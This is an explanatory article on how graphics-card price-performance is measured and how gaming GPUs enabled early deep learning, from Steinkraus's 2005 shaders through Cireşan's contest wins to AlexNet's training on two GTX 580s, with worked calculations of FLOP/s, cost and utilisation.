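# GPU price-performance from 2010 to 2020 and the start of the deep learning era

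## How graphics cards are compared on price and performance

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that draws images by doing a very large number of simple calculations at once. A graphics card is the circuit board that holds a GPU and its memory, though people often use the two names interchangeably. During the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on these cards. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks with many layers.

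The price-performance of a graphics card is the amount of arithmetic it can do per second for each dollar of its purchase price. Based on manufacturers' announced prices, this figure rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that most accounts treat as the start of the deep learning era, was trained on two gaming cards in a student's home computer.

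The closeness of these two developments raises the questions of how fast price-performance improved, which research experiments became affordable as a result, and how long individual researchers could still pay for them. Estimates of the rate of improvement vary a good deal with the number format, price and method used, so the measure needs some explanation.

### Why drawing and learning use the same arithmetic

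A video game stores a scene as a mesh of triangles. To show the scene from a new viewpoint, the GPU multiplies each triangle corner, represented by four numbers, by a matrix, a four-by-four table of numbers that encodes the rotation, movement and perspective. This takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions per corner. The GPU then computes a colour for every pixel the triangles cover, again mostly by multiplying and adding. *Next Generation GPU Architecture Code-named 'Fermi'* (2009), a presentation by Nvidia, the dominant GPU company, puts the load at 120 million pixels per second. Each pixel is independent, so the hardware can work on thousands at once.

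An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. A layer of 1,000 neurons that all take the same 1,000 inputs therefore needs a million multiplications and about as many additions for every example, and the neurons' outputs can all be computed at the same time. Together, these operations multiply a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. Calculating how to change each weight during training takes further matrix multiplications. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe matrix and vector multiplication as the core of AI computing, and say this is why GPUs suit it better than ordinary processors.

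A computer's central processing unit (CPU) has to finish any single chain of instructions quickly, even when every step depends on the last. Designers therefore devote much of the chip to caches, small and fast memories for recently used data, and to circuits that manage the flow of instructions. On a GPU, they devote more of the transistors to arithmetic units. When one calculation has to wait for data from memory, the GPU switches to another of the thousands it has in progress, so it can work with smaller caches. Nvidia's *CUDA C Programming Guide* (2012), the manual for the company's system for programming its GPUs to do work other than graphics, attributes the GPU's greater arithmetic speed to this difference in design.

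GPUs could already do far more arithmetic per second than CPUs at the start of the decade. Fatahalian (2011), in lecture slides for a course at Carnegie Mellon University, compared an AMD Radeon HD 5870 GPU with a four-core Intel Core i7 CPU. The GPU had about three times as many transistors (2.2 billion versus 730 million) and could do about 27 times as many operations per second (about 2.7 trillion versus 100 billion). This advantage holds only for work that splits into many independent pieces. A GPU also needs a host computer, whose CPU runs the rest of the program.

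### From a specification sheet to operations per dollar

A floating-point number is a number that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. One arithmetic operation on such numbers is a FLOP, and operations per second are written FLOP/s. A GFLOP/s is a billion FLOP/s, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion.

The peak performance of a card is the FLOP/s it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. For the standard units on a GPU, anyone can work it out from the specification sheet:

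peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × clock speed × 2

The clock speed is the number of ticks per second at which the units operate. The factor of 2 is included because each unit can complete one multiply-add instruction, D = A × B + C, per tick, and this counts as two operations.

Take the GeForce GTX 580, the gaming card that Nvidia launched on 9 November 2010 and the model that later trained AlexNet. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580*, an entry in an online database of graphics cards, lists 512 arithmetic units with a clock speed of 1,544 MHz, or 1.544 billion ticks per second:

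512 × 1.544 billion × 2 = 1,581 billion FLOP/s = 1.581 TFLOP/s

The same entry gives a clock speed of 772 MHz for the GPU as a whole. The card's arithmetic units ran at twice that rate, so calculating peak performance from 772 MHz gives half the true figure.

The GTX 580 launched at $499. Dividing its peak performance by that price gives about 3.17 GFLOP/s per dollar. Some studies invert the ratio, including *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that works on forecasting AI. In that form, the GTX 580 cost about 32 cents per GFLOP/s, and progress appears as a falling price.

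### Number formats

A FLOP/s figure means little unless the number format is given. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. FP16 uses 16 bits, keeps about three digits, and cannot represent a number larger than 65,504. Much of the arithmetic in deep learning can be done at this lower precision. FP16 numbers take up half the memory, and hardware that supports the format usually processes them faster.

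FP32 is the practical choice for comparing cards across the whole decade. Nvidia added hardware support for FP16 only in 2016, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues; programs had to emulate it in software on earlier cards. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a data series on cards for AI work, also uses FP32 throughout for consistency.

FP32 figures tend to understate what deep learning gained from the cards of the late 2010s, because they leave out tensor cores, circuits that do only small matrix multiplications. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) gives two peaks for Nvidia's V100, a server card of 2017: 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32, and 125 TFLOP/s in FP16 on its tensor cores. Programs that could use the tensor cores therefore had a peak about eight times the FP32 figure.

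### Peak performance and real programs

No real program keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a program achieves, and it is often low. The DAWNBench analysis found that entries to a 2018 competition for training networks quickly used as little as a tenth of the hardware's capacity. Utilisation can still be low on newer cards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the steady phase of a training run on Nvidia's B300 cards, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

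One common cause is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a card can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. The GTX 580 could move 192.4 billion bytes per second. An FP32 number occupies four bytes, so the card could move about 48 billion numbers per second, while its peak was 1,581 billion operations per second. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program had to do about 33 operations for every number it moved.

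How close a card comes to its peak speed depends on the task. Adding two long lists of numbers takes one operation for every three numbers moved between memory and the chip (two in, one out). At that ratio, the GTX 580 would have reached about 16 GFLOP/s, or 1% of its peak. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations on three million numbers, or about 670 operations per number moved if the program reuses numbers while they are on the chip. Neural networks spend most of their operations on matrix multiplication, so they can come much closer to the peak than many other programs, although they are slowed by other steps that resemble adding lists.

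Low utilisation does not distort a comparison between two cards if it is equally low on both. If a program reaches 30% of peak on an old card and 30% on a new one, the ratio of the peaks equals the ratio of the real speeds. However, there is some reason to doubt that this share stayed constant. Del Sozzo and colleagues looked at the fastest Nvidia server card of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that FP32 peak performance per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 21.8% a year. A program therefore has to do more operations per number moved to approach the peak of a newer card, and *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) argues that memory has become the main bottleneck for a range of AI tasks. For programs limited by memory, peak figures probably overstate the improvement. Measured speeds would show the real improvement, but no set of benchmarks covers all the cards of the period, so most studies of long-run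 trends use peak performance.

### What the ratio leaves out

FLOP/s per dollar also doesn't account for the size of a card's memory. The standard GTX 580 had 1.5 GB, and some manufacturers sold a version with 3 GB. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, lists the same peak performance and bandwidth for both. Only the 3 GB version could hold a network that needed 2 GB without splitting the work. Yet if that version cost more, it would rank lower on FLOP/s per dollar.

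These comparisons also leave out the cost of electricity. The GTX 580 drew up to 244 watts. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it continuously at that rate costs about $5 a week or $256 a year, which is about half the card's launch price. The omission matters a great deal for an owner who runs cards day and night, though hardly at all for a student who trains a network now and then.

A card's price excludes the rest of the computer, including the CPU, main memory, power supply and, for larger systems, the network that links the machines. A person who already owned a gaming computer could add a card for little more than the card's price, whereas a laboratory that built a cluster had to buy everything. Better software can also make a card faster after purchase, which a ratio of peak performance to price does not reflect.

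### Four kinds of price

The launch price is what the maker suggests when a card goes on sale. The street price is what shops and resellers charge, and the two can differ even on the first day. Nvidia told reviewers that the GTX 580 would cost $499, but Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 GF110 Fermi Video Card Review* found it at the online shop Newegg on launch morning for $559.99 to $589.99, before a temporary discount. By the afternoon, another shop had one for $499.99. At $560, the card delivered 2.82 GFLOP/s per dollar, 11% less than at its launch price.

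A graphics card's nominal price is its price in dollars at the time. Its real price is that price converted to the dollars of one chosen year, usually with the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), so that inflation does not distort comparisons between years. When there is inflation, the adjustment makes older cards look more expensive and progress since then look faster.

### Growth rates, doubling times and tenfold times

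Studies of price-performance express the speed of improvement in several ways, which are easy to convert. Suppose that price-performance grows by a constant fraction g each year, so that g = 0.25 stands for 25%. After t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting this equal to 2 or to 10 and solving for t gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

tenfold time = ln 10 / ln(1 + g) = 3.32 × doubling time

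The constant is 3.32 because a tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings. To estimate g from a set of cards, researchers usually plot the logarithm of price-performance against release date and fit a straight line, whose slope is ln(1 + g).

Epoch AI estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, based on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Multiplying by 3.32 gives about 8.2 years for a tenfold improvement, and the corresponding annual growth is 33%. Figures from studies that track the price of a GFLOP/s have to be converted before they can be compared with these, because when the price falls by 20% a year, a dollar buys 25% more each year (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

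Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in total improvement over a decade. Price-performance that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in ten years, compared with only tenfold if it doubles every three years.

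## 2005 to 2011: neural networks move onto gaming cards

Researchers were training neural networks on gaming cards several years before AlexNet. The first cards they used accepted only drawing instructions, and training on them was little faster than with well-written CPU code. By 2010, other groups were reporting speed-ups of 40 times or more. Researchers at Intel, the main maker of CPUs for personal computers, replied that such speed-ups came largely from comparing good GPU programs with poor CPU programs.

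### Networks written as drawing instructions

The 2005 paper *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, described how to train a small network on a graphics card. At Microsoft, where Steinkraus and Simard worked, training a handwriting recogniser could take more than three weeks. Specialised machine-learning hardware seemed a poor solution because it was usually expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end gaming card cost $200 to $500, and manufacturers regularly released faster ones that could still run the old programs.

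Graphics cards of that time drew triangles, and a programmer could supply a short program, called a pixel shader, which the card ran once for each pixel to work out its colour. Each pixel held four numbers. Steinkraus and colleagues stored the weights and the neurons' outputs as images, then had the card draw a rectangle whose colours were the numbers they wanted. To subtract one list from another, for example, a shader read a pixel from each of two stored images and wrote the difference into a third.

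This scheme was poorly suited to adding up many products, which is most of what a neuron does. The card treated every pixel as independent, so a shader could not add its result to its neighbour's. The program had to multiply in one drawing pass and add up the products over several more. The whole training procedure took about twenty different shaders.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output), an Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained the network 3.3 times as fast as ordinary code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 CPU. But Intel's library of tuned mathematical routines made the same CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the card was then only 1.5 times as fast as the CPU. With 200 hidden neurons, the tuned CPU code was faster than the card. The ATI Radeon X800 was faster than the Nvidia card, but it calculated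 with 24-bit numbers. Training adds up many tiny changes to the weights, and at that precision the finished network made about twice as many errors.

Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Simard extended the approach to convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. The group rewrote this computation as a multiplication of two large matrices. This and a tuned matrix library made the CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the original, while a GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, so most of the improvement was again available without a graphics card.

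### What CUDA changed

In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write GPU programs in a language much like C instead of having to express a calculation as a picture. A CUDA program runs as thousands of threads, each of which handles its own small piece of the data. Threads belong to groups called blocks, and those in the same block can exchange numbers through a small, fast memory on the chip and wait for one another to finish. This lets them work together to add up a neuron's products. Nvidia also supplied a library of matrix routines, so researchers didn't have to write all of the low-level code themselves.

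Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card still caused a delay with CUDA. This delay had already shaped the 2005 design. At the time, the connection carried about 1 GB per second to the card and much less in the other direction. The network with 1,000 hidden neurons had about 794,000 weights, which take up 3.2 MB in FP32. Sending them to the card would have taken about 3.2 milliseconds, nearly as long as the 3.4 milliseconds the GeForce took for an entire training update.

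Transfers remained a problem on later cards. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds on their system, and that transfers took most of that time. They put the calculation at 0.5% of the total. That is too low, because two billion operations would take about 3 milliseconds even at their card's peak of 622 GFLOP/s, but transfers would still take most of the time.

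Their solution, like that of Steinkraus and colleagues, was to keep all the weights in the card's memory throughout training. The program copied training examples to the card in large batches and fetched the weights when training ended. The card's memory therefore limited the size of the network. At four bytes per weight, a card with 1 GB could hold at most about 250 million weights, and fewer in practice because it also had to store examples and intermediate results.

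### Stanford: from weeks to a day

Raina and colleagues at Stanford University wanted to train much larger deep belief networks than anyone had before. A deep belief network learns from unlabelled data, one layer at a time. Each layer computes its outputs from an example, reconstructs the example from those outputs, and adjusts its weights to improve the reconstruction. The group was aiming for 100 million weights, while four recent networks it looked up had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million.

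They used a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 arithmetic units and 1 GB of memory, in a computer with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU. For comparison, they ran the same training on the CPU alone, using the faster of two tuned matrix libraries. They measured how long single layers of different sizes took to process a million examples, and counted data transfers in the GPU's time.

| Inputs × neurons | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
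|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The group wanted to use tens of millions of examples. Training the largest layer on ten million would take about two weeks on the CPU and five hours on the card.

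The timings reported by Raina and colleagues suggest that the larger speed-ups came more from the CPU slowing down than from the GPU getting faster. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the CPU's time per weight almost quadrupled, while the GPU's fell by only 13%. Raina and colleagues instead attributed the larger speed-ups to the GPU, which can keep more of its units busy when the matrices are large.

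The gains were smaller for other kinds of model. In one design, each group of neurons took input from only a small patch of the image, so the program had to multiply many small matrices, and the card was about ten times as fast as the CPU. That still cut the training time of a four-layer network with 96 million weights from several weeks to about a day. For sparse coding, a method that represents each image as a combination of a few building blocks, the card was 5 to 15 times as fast.

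### Toronto: small photographs and speech

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* (Krizhevsky, 2009) described a convolutional network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. Alex Krizhevsky, a University of Toronto student who later trained AlexNet, found no existing CUDA program for the type of convolution he needed, so he wrote one. His program ran 125 to 150 times as fast as the equivalent code on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo CPU, and convolutions accounted for 90% of the training time.

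The network trained on the group's 60,000 images in about 20 minutes, so one person could try many designs in a day. The network classified 58% of test images correctly, compared with about 50% for a network without convolutions and 65% for the best other method Krizhevsky had tried.

Other members of the Toronto group were using GPUs for speech recognition. In 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton trained deep belief networks to recognise phones, the sounds that make up words. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, their best network had an error rate of 23.0%, lower than earlier methods had achieved.

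### Lugano: plain networks and contest wins

The Stanford and Toronto speech groups both used layer-by-layer training, which many researchers then thought necessary for deep networks. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, tested whether an older, simpler method would work with enough computing power. They used standard backpropagation to train networks in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer. Backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the group used it to change the weights slightly after every image.

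The five networks had between 1.3 million and 12.1 million weights. The group trained them on a single GTX 280 and distorted the training digits afresh before each pass, so the same image rarely appeared twice. The largest network performed best. It trained for 114.5 hours and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, and a difference of four images is weak evidence that the new network was better. The more important finding is that a plain network could match much more complicated methods.

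The card ran the main training steps 40 times as fast as the CPU. At the CPU's speed, the 114.5 hours would have become about six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment only partly supports this. Older networks of the same type were much smaller because larger ones took too long to train, and the card removed that obstacle. But the distorted digits were also essential, and the method of distorting them came from earlier research on algorithms.

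They also estimated that computing power per euro had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, doubling every 1.0 to 1.5 years. Epoch AI later estimated a much slower doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs, or a 17-fold improvement per decade.

In 2011, the same group moved on to convolutional networks. Their networks are now often called DanNet, after Dan Cireşan, who wrote the GPU code. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported the best published results on three benchmarks, with error rates of 0.35% on MNIST, 2.53% on NORB (photographs of toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes). The program let users change the number and size of layers freely, and deeper networks did better than shallow ones.

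The group ran these networks on GTX 480 and GTX 580 gaming cards. In the same year, its networks won contests in recognising handwritten Chinese characters and German traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than human volunteers on the traffic signs. Gaming cards had therefore helped deep networks win image-recognition contests before AlexNet, though with smaller images.

### Intel's objection

*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, June 2010) challenged claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs. The researchers, who all worked for Intel, compared a GTX 280 with a Core i7-960, a quad-core Intel CPU, on 14 short programs that perform many independent calculations, including matrix multiplication, convolution, sorting and a fluid simulation. They tuned most of the programs separately for each chip and used existing versions where good ones were available.

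The card was 2.5 times as fast as the CPU on average. This is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results than an ordinary average, which would be about 3.6. The card was about 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, but slower at sorting and at one type of physics calculation. It was 3.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication (364 versus 94 GFLOP/s) and 2.8 times as fast at convolution, the two tasks closest to neural networks.

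Lee and colleagues attributed the much larger published figures partly to comparisons with weak CPUs, such as those made for laptops, and partly to poor CPU code. One earlier study of a fluid simulation had reported a 114-fold speed-up. After the Intel group divided the work among all the CPU's cores, used instructions that process several numbers at once, and rearranged the data in memory, the GPU was only five times faster.

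A machine learning result supports this explanation. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (2008), Catanzaro and colleagues compared a GPU program with two CPU programs that did the same job. The GPU program was 81 to 138 times as fast as a widely used CPU program, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as one that Catanzaro's team had written.

The neural-network results fit this pattern too. In Raina's method, each weight takes part in about five multiply-adds, or ten operations, per example. The largest layer needed about 450 trillion operations for a million examples. Dividing by the training times gives about 260 GFLOP/s for the GTX 280, or 42% of its peak, but only 3.6 GFLOP/s for the CPU. That is 7% of the CPU's peak if each core could do eight operations per clock cycle, as Core i7 cores could. The Intel group reached 92% on matrix multiplication.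 If the CPU had reached that level here, the card would have been about 6 times as fast instead of 73 times.

The same calculation for Krizhevsky's main convolution gives 244 GFLOP/s on the card and about 2 GFLOP/s on the CPU, which is 5% of the CPU's two-core peak.

Better code would probably have closed less of the gap for Cireşan and colleagues. Their program changed the weights after every image, so it did only a few operations on each weight before fetching the next, and its speed depended heavily on memory bandwidth. The GTX 280 could move 141 GB per second, about 13 times as much as the Core 2 Quad CPU in their computer, which could move about 10.7 GB per second to and from main memory.

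Intel's test design drew criticism. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) noted that the card dated from June 2008 and the CPU from October 2009. Andy Keane, who ran Nvidia's GPU computing business, listed ten real programs whose users had recorded speed-ups of 100 times or more, according to HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010). He also doubted that the Intel group had tuned its GPU code properly. The users' examples don't settle the dispute, because they may have the weakness that Lee and colleagues described.

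The Intel group left out the time needed to move data to and from the card, which favoured the GPU, and acknowledged that its GPU figures were therefore upper limits. The omission matters less for neural networks that keep their weights on the card.

HPCwire also described a Georgia Institute of Technology study, partly funded by Intel, which found that a GPU performed only as well as one or two quad-core CPUs. The study used scientific calculations with irregular memory access. Neural networks consist mainly of regular matrix multiplications, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPUs run them.

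### Adding the price

Lee and colleagues compared chips without considering price. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, objected that buyers care about performance per dollar. He scaled Intel's average of 2.5 up to a newer card, the $390 AMD Radeon HD 5870, which had 4.37 times the peak performance of the GTX 280, and estimated that it delivered 16 times as much performance per dollar as the CPU. This estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that even programs limited by memory speed up in proportion to peak performance.

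The advantage is smaller when the comparison uses the cards that researchers actually used. The GTX 280 had a suggested price of $649 (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 260 and GeForce GTX 280 Announced*, 2008). Nvidia cut it to $499 four weeks later (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 260 and GeForce 280 GTX Price Cuts Now Official*, 2008).

The table divides each speed-up by the ratio of the card's launch price to the CPU's price. Intel (2009) listed the Core i7-960 at $562. The Core 2 Quad that Cireşan and colleagues used cost $316 in early 2008, according to Techgage's *Intel Core 2 Duo E8400 3.0GHz*. Raina and colleagues did not name their CPU, but its clock speed matches the Core 2 Duo E8500's, which cost $266 according to Legit Reviews' *Intel Core 2 Duo E8500 Processor Review*. These are Intel's prices for orders of 1,000 chips, so an individual would have paid somewhat more.

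| Test | Speed-up | Card price / CPU price | Speed-up per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, smallest layer | 12.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Raina and colleagues, largest layer | 72.6 | 2.4 | 30 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | 40 | 2.1 | 19 |
| Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, convolution | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, average | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

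At the reduced price of $499, the figures in the last column would be 30% higher, though CPU prices were falling too. Intel (2008) listed the E8500 at $183 by that December.

With well-tuned code on both, the GTX 280 offered roughly two to four times as much neural-network arithmetic per dollar as a good CPU. That range applies only to buyers who already had a computer for the card. If a buyer also had to buy a Core i7-960 to run it, the advantage in matrix multiplication would fall from 3.4 times to 1.8 times.

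For most researchers, however, the practical advantage was probably larger. Lee and colleagues were specialists in getting the most out of Intel's chips. Raina and colleagues used one of the best CPU libraries available and still reached only about 7% of their CPU's estimated peak on the largest layer. Adding a second CPU was also harder than adding a card, because it usually meant buying another computer and dividing the training between the two. Cireşan and colleagues considered dividing the training difficult because of communication delays between machines.

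## 2011 to 2012: training AlexNet on two GTX 580s

By 2011, networks trained on gaming cards had won several image-recognition contests, but only on small images and small datasets. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, was a much harder test. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet contest with AlexNet, which Krizhevsky had trained on two GTX 580s in his bedroom. One training run took less than a week and cost roughly $14 in electricity and wear on the cards. Finding the winning design took about a year of such runs.

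### How the project began

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, began planning ImageNet in 2006. She wanted pictures of every noun in English. Her team collected images from the internet and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. When the team finished in 2009, the dataset was several orders of magnitude larger than any before it, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025).

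The annual ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels for each test image, and its top-5 error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The best entry's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, according to ImageNet's results slides.

Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, thought a large neural network could do far better. In Lex Fridman's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he gave two reasons. First, James Martens had trained a ten-layer network in 2010 without layer-by-layer training. Second, people recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period, so ten layers ought to be enough. He mainly doubted whether there was enough computing power to train a big enough network, until he saw how fast Krizhevsky's GPU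 code was.

Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, had kept working on his convolution program since 2009. In June 2011 he set up a project page for a new version, cuda-convnet, whose convolution code he described as several times faster than his earlier routines. The page lists one network that reached an error rate of 26% on CIFAR-10 in 80 seconds, and another that reached 11% in 75 minutes. His 2009 network had taken about 20 minutes to reach 42%. A GTX 580 had only 2.5 times the peak performance of the GTX 280 he used in 2009, so better code and better network design must account for much of the improvement.

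According to Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough*, Hinton resisted the idea at first because people had to label the images, and he wanted networks to discover categories on their own. He later said on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that Yann LeCun of New York University had also realised that a convolutional network could win, but that nobody in LeCun's laboratory would take on the project.

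Hinton bought the two cards himself. In 2009, he had told about a thousand researchers at a conference that they should buy Nvidia GPUs for machine learning. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company declined.

Krizhevsky put the cards in a computer at his parents' house. Over the next year, he repeatedly adjusted and retrained the network. Quartz reported that it took six months to match the best existing methods and another six to reach the results the team submitted.

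### The network and its results

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network with eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional. In the last three, every neuron connects to all the outputs of the previous layer. The final layer has 1,000 neurons, one for each category.

The table shows how the network's weights and multiply-adds are distributed across its layers, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper. The number of multiply-adds in a layer is its number of neurons times the number of inputs to each neuron.

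| Layer | Size | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 0.03 | 92 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 0.31 | 224 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 0.88 | 150 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 0.66 | 112 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 0.44 | 75 |
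| 6, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 37.7 | 38 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 neurons | 16.8 | 17 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 neurons | 4.1 | 4 |

AlexNet has about 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons. Its convolutional layers hold 4% of the weights but account for 92% of the arithmetic, because the network applies each filter at hundreds or thousands of positions. Speeding up convolution was therefore the most effective way for Krizhevsky to shorten training.

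The team's contest entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network of the design above had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4%. The other two networks had an extra convolutional layer, and the team first trained them on all 15 million images that ImageNet contained at the time.

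The team also tested the network on the 2010 contest's images, whose correct labels were public. Its top-5 error rate was 17.0%, and its top-1 error rate, which counts only the first label, was 37.5%. The best published results before that were 25.7% and 45.7%. (An outdated abstract on the conference's website still gives 18.9% and 39.7% for the network.)

Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. The three researchers formed a small company, and technology companies bid for it in an auction at a casino hotel on Lake Tahoe in late 2012. Hinton told Mitchell that they stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work at Google.

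### How the cards shaped the network

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two GTX 580s with 3 GB of memory each, twice the standard amount. The network was still too big for one card. They wrote that its size was "limited mainly by the amount of memory available on current GPUs" and by the training time they would accept. They expected faster cards and larger datasets alone to improve their results.

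AlexNet's 60 million weights, at four bytes each, took up only 240 MB. The program also had to store the most recent change to each weight and every neuron's output for each of the 128 images in a batch, because backpropagation uses those outputs to calculate the next changes. One set of outputs for a batch took up another 333 MB, and the error signals and other intermediate results needed further space. In slides for a talk in October 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) put the total at about 2 GB on each card, so a standard 1.5 GB card could not have held its half of the network.

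Krizhevsky put half of each layer's filters or neurons on each card. The cards could read and write each other's memory without going through the computer's main memory. To limit this traffic, he let them exchange data only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer received input from all of the second layer, on both cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers received input only from filters on their own card. The fully connected layers received input from both cards.

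Limiting some filters to input from one card also reduced the arithmetic, because each of those filters had half as many weights and needed half as many multiply-adds. If the second, fourth and fifth layers had used both cards' outputs, the network would have needed about 1,120 million multiply-adds per image instead of 711 million.

To measure the benefit of the second card, the team trained a network on one card, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. The two-card network's top-1 error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower, and its top-5 error rate was 1.2 points lower. The comparison slightly favours the one-card network, which kept its last convolutional layer and fully connected layers at full size. It had about as many weights as the two-card network but still fitted on one card, which suggests that the outputs of the convolutional layers filled the memory.

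If the second card's 1.2-point improvement also applied to the 2012 images, a single network trained on one card would have had a top-5 error rate of about 19.4%. That is still almost seven points lower than the runner-up's, so the team probably could have won without the second card.

The two-card network took slightly less time to train than the one-card network. Judging by the layer sizes, the one-card network needed about 385 million multiply-adds per image, while each card in the pair did about 355 million, or 8% fewer. Exchanging data between the cards therefore can't have taken much time.

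The rest of the computer was easily fast enough to keep up with the cards. While they trained on one batch of images, the program copied the next batch to them, the CPU cropped and altered a third, and the disk supplied a fourth. The compressed training images took up 27 GB, and one pass through them took about an hour and a half, so the disk had to deliver only about 5 MB per second. Training also used about 5 GB of main memory, which a good home computer could provide.

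The public version of cuda-convnet did not support multiple GPUs. Krizhevsky added multi-GPU support in its successor, *cuda-convnet2*, in 2014. The Computer History Museum published the original 2012 AlexNet code in March 2025, after five years of work with Google, which had acquired the code.

### The arithmetic in one training run

The multiply-adds in the table total 711 million per image, or 724 million under another reading of the paper's slightly inconsistent numbers for the first layer. A forward pass, in which the network calculates its outputs for one image, takes about 1.43 billion FLOP, counting each multiply-add as two operations.

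Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because backpropagation adds two sets of multiplications at each layer, each requiring about as much arithmetic as that layer's forward pass. One set is used to find how much each input contributed to the error, and the other to find how to change each weight.

Krizhevsky trained the network for roughly 90 passes through the 1.2 million images:

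1.43 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP

This took five to six days. At their peak performance of 1.581 TFLOP/s each, two GTX 580s could have done this much in 5.5 days:

2 × 1.581 trillion × 5.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP

Utilisation was therefore about 31%. The cards processed about 227 images per second and together averaged almost 1 TFLOP/s.

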